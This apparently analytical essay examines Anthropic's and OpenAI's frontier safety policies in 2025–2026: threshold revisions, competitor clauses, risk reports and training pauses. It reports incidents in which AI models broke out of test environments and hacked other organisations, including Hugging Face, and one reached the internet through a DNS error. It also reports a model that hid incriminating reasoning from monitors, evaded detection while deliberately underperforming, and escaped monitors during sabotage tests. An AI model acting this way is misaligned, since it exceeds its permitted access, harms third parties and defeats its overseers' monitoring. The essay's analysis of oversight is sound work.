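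The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about it. If they want to justify a high risk by pointing out that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve. This rule is useful because it forces executives to state openly that competition is their reason, instead of letting it influence their estimate of the danger.

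Appendix A contains the remaining commitments to delay. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
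| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Neither | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also promises to try to adopt any major safeguard that a rival has introduced, if it can do so at no greater cost, but it does not promise to delay its work until the safeguard is in place.

The table's last row matters most because it includes the race against careless rivals that Anthropic expects. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards because it was unsure about its own model, but under version 3 it has no obligation to delay when it is unsure about its rivals. Appendix A therefore works as a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer go ahead because of what rivals do. OpenAI's framework has one too.

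Version 3 was a rule revision by the definition used here. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and most of its reasons concerned politics, competition and what one company could achieve alone. It did not claim that its models had proved safer. Anthropic had just decided that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, so it was not defying a finding about a particular model. But after the revision, a later finding would not automatically stop its work.

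Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the promise could never change, but a weaker one to people who took the policy's opening description at face value, which mentioned safeguards but not competitors.

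The research organisation GovAI is more forgiving. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. But it also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

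| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause even when Appendix A does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Threshold for automated research revised again. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and the company must disclose that it has made redactions |

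The threshold for automated research caused the most trouble. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that the rate of progress itself had to double, so if models normally gained 10 points a year on some test, they would have to gain 20. Doubling each researcher's output was not enough, because that might add only a few points if the company was short of computing power.

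Version 3.4 dealt with a subtler case. Suppose progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without help from AI, but stayed at 10 with it. AI would then have doubled the pace. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might stay level. The reasoning makes sense, since the threshold was supposed to detect runaway acceleration. Still, this was the third wording in less than five months, and Anthropic wrote it while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

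The change to the weapons threshold in May is easier to criticise. Before, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team to create a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that could save such a team months of work, but not replace a specialist, might have crossed only the old threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. The company had less to gain from this change than a fishing minister gains from a lower stock threshold, because crossing it would only have required Anthropic to extend its existing safeguards to more uses.

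### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for version 3 has three premises. One is that tests leave a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the models are safe. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon with their help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, the company has stronger models than the one tested.

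Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with Opus 4 and responded by adding safeguards, so ambiguity does not obviously favour dropping the promise. The company claims only that it can take precautions when the evidence is unclear but can't persuade rivals and governments to join in. Critics replied that Anthropic's inability to measure the capabilities that should make it pause shows that self-regulation does not work. Mowshowitz reports a similar view from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Wildeford would consider Anthropic's experiment in governing itself largely a failure if the company does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead.

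The company's second premise was that governments would not act soon. It had hoped its thresholds would prompt them to, but in February 2026 it described a political climate opposed to regulation. Even Mowshowitz agreed that government action had been painfully slow. The premise has since weakened. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. President Trump opposed it, but the White House has since endorsed outside evaluators inside AI companies. If Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because of politics, it now has a reason to consider restoring some of it.

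The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that if one careful developer stops, the others continue and the least careful ones set the pace. The developer that stopped also can no longer do safety research on the best models. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Countries that fish mackerel face the same problem when one of them cuts its quota alone.

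The argument against pausing works only if a pause by Anthropic would increase the risk from other developers by more than it reduces the risk from Anthropic's own models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few years is 5% if everyone carries on, and that 1 percentage point of this comes from Anthropic's models. A pause would remove that point but increase the risk from everyone else, because careless rivals would gain customers and influence. If the increase is half a point, the total falls to 4.5% and Anthropic should pause, but if it is 2 points, the total rises to 6% and Anthropic should carry on. There is no agreed method for estimating the increase, so the case against pausing also depends on an unquantified risk.

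The comparison with mackerel also fails if the developer that pauses is in the lead. A country that keeps its fishing boats in port does not slow its neighbours' boats, but rivals learn from the leading AI company and hurry to catch up with it. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic seems to have been ahead when it adopted version 3, since by his account it led by several months that February. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation in which a lone pause would do harm had "not yet arisen".

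Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large and that developers can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he adds. This reverses the burden of proof, because the 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop unless it had adequate safeguards, whereas now it would stop only after becoming convinced that developers could not build AI safely.

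The point about authoritarian states supports limiting the length of a pause, but not ruling one out. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months in general, so a two-month pause would use up between a sixth and a third of it.

Anthropic also argued that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. The old policy might therefore eventually have forced Anthropic to stop for a long time. Whether that was a flaw or the policy's purpose depends on how dangerous the models would be without such security.

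*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives a better reason for Amodei's opposition to earlier calls for a pause. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study deception and hacking in models capable of both. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, this makes the argument for slowing down stronger in 2026 than when Anthropic first promised to do so.

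### Mythos and the summer's incidents

The act of restraint that set Anthropic back the most came after it had dropped its promise to pause. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until their general release in June. The partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers had similar tools. In a statement that Mowshowitz published, Amodei says the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

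Amodei was defending the company's record when he wrote this, so he had a reason to emphasise the cost. But the delay was real, and it followed the logic of the 2023 policy, since the company waited until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. No rule required the delay, because the thresholds in version 3 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

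The delay is also evidence against the company's argument. Anthropic held back its best model for about four months without any agreement from its rivals, and over roughly the same period its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. This suggests that a leading developer can afford more restraint on its own than version 3 promises. It does not prove that a developer could afford a full pause, because partners were using the model throughout and Anthropic kept developing new ones.

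In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training because of such unauthorised actions. According to Fortune (2026), it had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, and it also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Safety experts welcomed the pauses but wanted more. Axios noted that OpenAI had taken similar steps and that neither company was stopping.

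Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, compiled a list of opposing evidence. It included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, version 3 itself and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that the company needed a flexible policy. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better. Neither list proves much, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still develop dangerous models as fast as it can. It matters more whether Anthropic holds back when its own assessment shows that it should.

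### The Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3 in February. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR reviewed that section with access to non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

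The second report, published on 14 August, was less reassuring. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than in February, because its models now scored too high on the best tests for the results to be informative.

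The August report also revealed that the filters against biological weapons, part of the safeguards Anthropic had added for Opus 4, did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the records that would have exposed the problem. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear sign of malicious use.

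The gap opened the month the company adopted the filters, and it lasted past the start of version 3. The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. So a company can follow its policy in good faith and still be wrong about whether its safeguards are working. The old promise would not have prevented this, because it depended on the company's own belief that its safeguards were in place.

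Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger study. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

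The larger study found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in the computing power used for training. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The explanation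 is reasonable, since the information could be dangerous in the hands of careless rivals. But the information is also commercially valuable, as he acknowledged, so readers cannot tell which concern mattered more in each case.

### A threshold met in November

An improvement of 1.9 times, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, is just below the policy's threshold of 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic, which was about to list its shares on the stock market, told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic filed an amendment on 10 November stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations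 of current ones.

Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast and admitting that it had crossed the threshold, even after changing the threshold's definition in July. It could instead have used the wide margin of error to say that nobody knew whether progress had doubled, and the previous day it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

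Under the 2023 design, crossing the threshold would have meant that Anthropic needed adequate safeguards before it trained or released more models of that kind. Under version 3.4, Appendix A applies to such models instead, and any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers them must have an outside review. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could easily conclude that neither condition holds.

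Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion. In the space of eleven days, the company issued the safety assessment for a new model, declared that it had met the threshold for automated research and completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Tech Trenches similarly compares the company's earlier rule changes with its fundraising, but does not claim that one caused the other. That caution is justified, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any change to the policy would have come close to the date of a record valuation. Still, the listing probably made a long pause harder, since the company now has public shareholders who bought shares expecting it to grow.

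### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to better protect its model weights and to meet a higher standard for aligning models with human values before training began. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety work, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

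Some news reports described this as a product delay. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* said the new Claude would come out in January, although the article explained that the delay concerned pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. Postponing pretraining is different from withholding a finished model from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or from keeping a new model away from the company's own researchers. METR's study described three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Delaying the start of pretraining for a later model does not restrict what the company does with those three.

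Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic would normally make as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about eleven weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose 8% to $99. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not show that the delay did the company no harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors severely punish any company that slows down alone.

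The announcement also counts against a strict reading of Anthropic's own argument. The company raised its standards before training a dangerous model and delayed the model until it met them, without requiring rivals to do the same. This is close to what it promised in 2023, except that Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes. It may also extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the new measures over time. Until then, the company can drop them without revising its policy.

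Outsiders also cannot verify the delay, because Anthropic had not published a date for the training run before it announced the postponement. Large projects often slip because chips arrive late or engineers find faults, and a company whose run was going to start in January anyway could present that schedule as a voluntary delay. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and reassigning more than 100 people would be a lot of effort to keep up a pretence.

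In his September essay, Amodei proposed addressing this sort of problem by having outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. He called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to the arrangement and has begun working with such evaluators. They could look at planning documents from before November and report whether the training run was really due to start then. METR's experience suggests they will also need the right to publish what they find.

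## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on competitors

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it did not want to stop while careless rivals carried on. OpenAI had addressed the same worry ten months earlier, in April 2025, by allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model with weaker ones.

The permission is a short clause in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which began as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI does not appear to have used it. But in September 2026 the company released a model it had placed at the framework's highest danger level, and the release showed how the rest of the procedure works under pressure.

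### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
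| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

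A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the stricter safeguards for Critical models, and the framework required it to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. If the group is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends release. The chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the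 decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has much less power than the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA after the Columbia accident. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can make decisions without it. The chief executive can therefore override the group without breaking any rule, and only the board can then stop the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), by a critic of AI companies' safety policies, predicts that neither the group nor the board would successfully resist the leadership.

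An override would at least leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Outside advice is optional. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, whose role is only advisory.

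The framework does not specify an acceptable probability of disaster. Stein-Perlman objects that "sufficiently minimize" commits OpenAI to almost nothing, since it could describe the right level of protection for any model. A number might not be much better, given how little anyone knows about these probabilities. But OpenAI could still have stated in advance which test results would rule out a release.

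### What changed in April 2025

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the first version, OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. The new version allows the release of models rated High, or even Critical, with adequate safeguards. This loosened the policy less than it seems to, because the old limit applied to a model's score with its safeguards switched on. A dangerous model could get a low score by refusing to answer the testers, even if a determined user could trick it into helping. OpenAI now calls that way of testing safeguards flawed and assesses a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately.

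OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by monitoring how people use its products. One researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society as a whole, but he did not think this excused OpenAI.

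The first version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had identified yet. Stein-Perlman was glad to see it go, since it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. It is hard to set a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of. But OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it can measure the ability behind it, which also excludes dangers for which nobody has a good test yet. The rule still allows unquantified risks, because a company can test whether a model helps novices make a weapon without knowing how likely an attack is. OpenAI puts some of the excluded dangers in "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. These include a model's ability to work towards harmful goals for long periods without direction and its ability to undermine its own safeguards.

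The update also dropped two promises from the first version, that independent auditors would check the test results and that OpenAI would test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had not kept either promise. Dropping them made the framework a more accurate description of what OpenAI did, but it also removed a standard that outsiders could have held the company to.

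The new version was stronger in other ways. It addressed the danger that a model inside the company might act against its developers' wishes, which the first version had covered in a single sentence. It also introduced the Safeguards Report.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so an attack that killed 500 would count as a catastrophe under this framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. It brings back persuasion as "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It has no competitor clause. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

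### Taking the competitor clause apart

The clause allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet four conditions to do so, which it also summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Condition | Who checks it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's model has really changed the risk | OpenAI | It may have only public evidence about the rival's safeguards |
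| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | Anyone | Outsiders may not notice an adjustment that OpenAI keeps quiet |
| The adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk | OpenAI | Nobody has an agreed way to measure this, and "meaningfully" has no definition |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's | OpenAI, which promises to share information supporting its claim | A tiny difference might be enough |

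Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon, and its filters stop only half of all dangerous requests. OpenAI has an equally capable model whose filters stop 99%, but they also block many harmless questions, and biologists are moving to the rival. OpenAI wants to loosen its filters so that they stop 90%. Each model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year. All these figures are invented.

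OpenAI tests the rival's model, confirms its weakness, and announces the change. OpenAI's filters would still be much more protective than the rival's. The effect on overall risk is harder to determine. At present, 10 dangerous requests succeed on OpenAI's model and 500 on the rival's, for a total of 510. With looser filters, the total would be 600, an increase of 18%.

OpenAI could reply that people it turns away try the rival, where half of them succeed. The strict filters would then lead to 10 + 495 + 500 = 1,005 successes and the looser ones to 100 + 450 + 500 = 1,050, an increase of only 4.5%. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers switch models, and the framework does not state whether 4.5% or 18% would be a meaningful increase.

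If the rival had no filters and everyone OpenAI refused went there, all 2,000 requests would succeed whatever OpenAI did. So the clause gives OpenAI the most freedom when its rival is the most careless. This makes sense for a single decision, because strict filters would then protect nobody and only drive away biologists. But two careful developers could each loosen their filters for this reason, and if the careless rival later fixed its model, their models would be the dangerous ones. The clause does not require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again.

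Critics worried about this kind of race. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stein-Perlman distrusts OpenAI and does not expect it to stay more protective than a rival, but he approved of the clause. He thought a promise to announce lower standards was better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. His view seems right if the alternative is that OpenAI lowers its standards in secret.

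The ordinary procedure leaves a larger gap. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that rivals' models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the clause, so OpenAI would not have to meet the four conditions or announce anything.

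OpenAI's statements about its 2026 releases do not mention the clause. Its best opportunity to invoke it came with the model Astra that summer, when Anthropic had already put its Mythos-class models on general release. OpenAI instead said that Astra's own safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders cannot tell how much Mythos affected that judgment.

Other developers also leave themselves room to respond to rivals. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it set no conditions like OpenAI's. In Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had an equally capable model, Meta's could therefore fall below the threshold without Meta deciding to relax a safeguard. OpenAI avoided that problem in biology by comparing its models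 with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't change when rivals' models improve.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

The procedure depends on thorough tests, which take time. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

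The company has a point, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. The 2025 framework relies on such tests for every release and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials, when the Safety Advisory Group wants them. But people outside the company may need weeks to find out what a model can do with better tools or cleverer instructions, and OpenAI itself treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Stein-Perlman suggested a safety buffer below each threshold, like the one Anthropic had dropped. OpenAI's framework had no such buffer, which would let a developer finish some tests after release without much extra risk.

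OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new framework. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The model probably added little danger, because OpenAI already sold more capable ones. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when the case is unclear, so the company decides when it must publish a report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that developers had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations.

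Late safety reports were common at other companies too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's safety information about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report the following month. A late report can still help researchers, but it arrives too late for anyone outside the company to use it to argue against the release.

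### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models broke out of their isolated environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

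OpenAI had foreseen something like this in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which warned that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. The framework required protection against misbehaviour by the model itself before any model treated as High in cybersecurity was used on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI had been treating models as High since February 2026. But Stein-Perlman had pointed out that the wording left unclear whether all such models needed this protection or only those that could also act for long periods without direction.

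The testing created part of the danger. To learn the most an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse requests, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards for this reason. The framework's strictest rules applied to releases and to Critical models, but the accident happened earlier, while the company was still measuring what its models could do.

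OpenAI gave its fullest account of the failure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, and had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. After the attack, it paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly, and extended monitoring to all tests and training runs in which its stronger models used tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

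Two weeks later OpenAI added that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That does not explain why models that needed to run without those safeguards could reach the internet.

Even after the repairs, a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September by using a configuration error in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models that summer.

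### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", but "hopefully not too long". Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said the work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

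OpenAI restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. The framework actually required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards, but OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale while it worked them out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when tests cannot rule this out, so OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that in August it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical.

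OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it promised a revision, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's release announcements still cited the existing framework, and the company described the new safeguards in blog posts. Within the same four weeks, while customers were waiting, it therefore decided both what a Critical model needed and whether Astra had it. Standards written before anyone knew Astra's results would have been much harder to fit to the model.

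The evidence for release was mixed. In tests with disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

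An attacker would then still have to get past other filters and monitoring. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that security teams would lose some legitimate uses of the model during a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

OpenAI based another test on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks, along with bait that they could reach only by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in situations like the Hugging Face attack, but weaker evidence about situations OpenAI has not thought of.

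OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports the most worrying result, which is that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could avoid detection, and it sometimes escaped the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that this happened mostly when testers had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that the model broke fewer safety rules overall. But monitoring was supposed to be the backup in case the model misbehaved, and OpenAI released Astra knowing that this backup had become less reliable.

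On the published evidence, the release was not an override, since OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and its announcements mention no objection from the Safety Advisory Group. The company also accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. It departed from the framework by replacing a halt with a partial slowdown. This may have been safe enough, but outsiders have only OpenAI's judgment to rely on.

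### The proposal of 30 November

Hours after Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even an AI system with perfectly good intentions if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

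OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. To cross the first, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI might have difficulty doing this itself, because Astra had just become harder to monitor.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity together with other tests for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text that actually come next. If a model gave three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity 4.

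OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). One cause is that they divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. A developer who treats the word as a single piece gets a perplexity of 16, while one who splits it into two pieces with probabilities of 1/4 each gets 4, although both models predict the word equally well. Developers could fix this by agreeing to measure prediction per character.

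A harder problem is that perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks instead of accurate prediction. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss some of the progress that had just alarmed the company, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants other tests.

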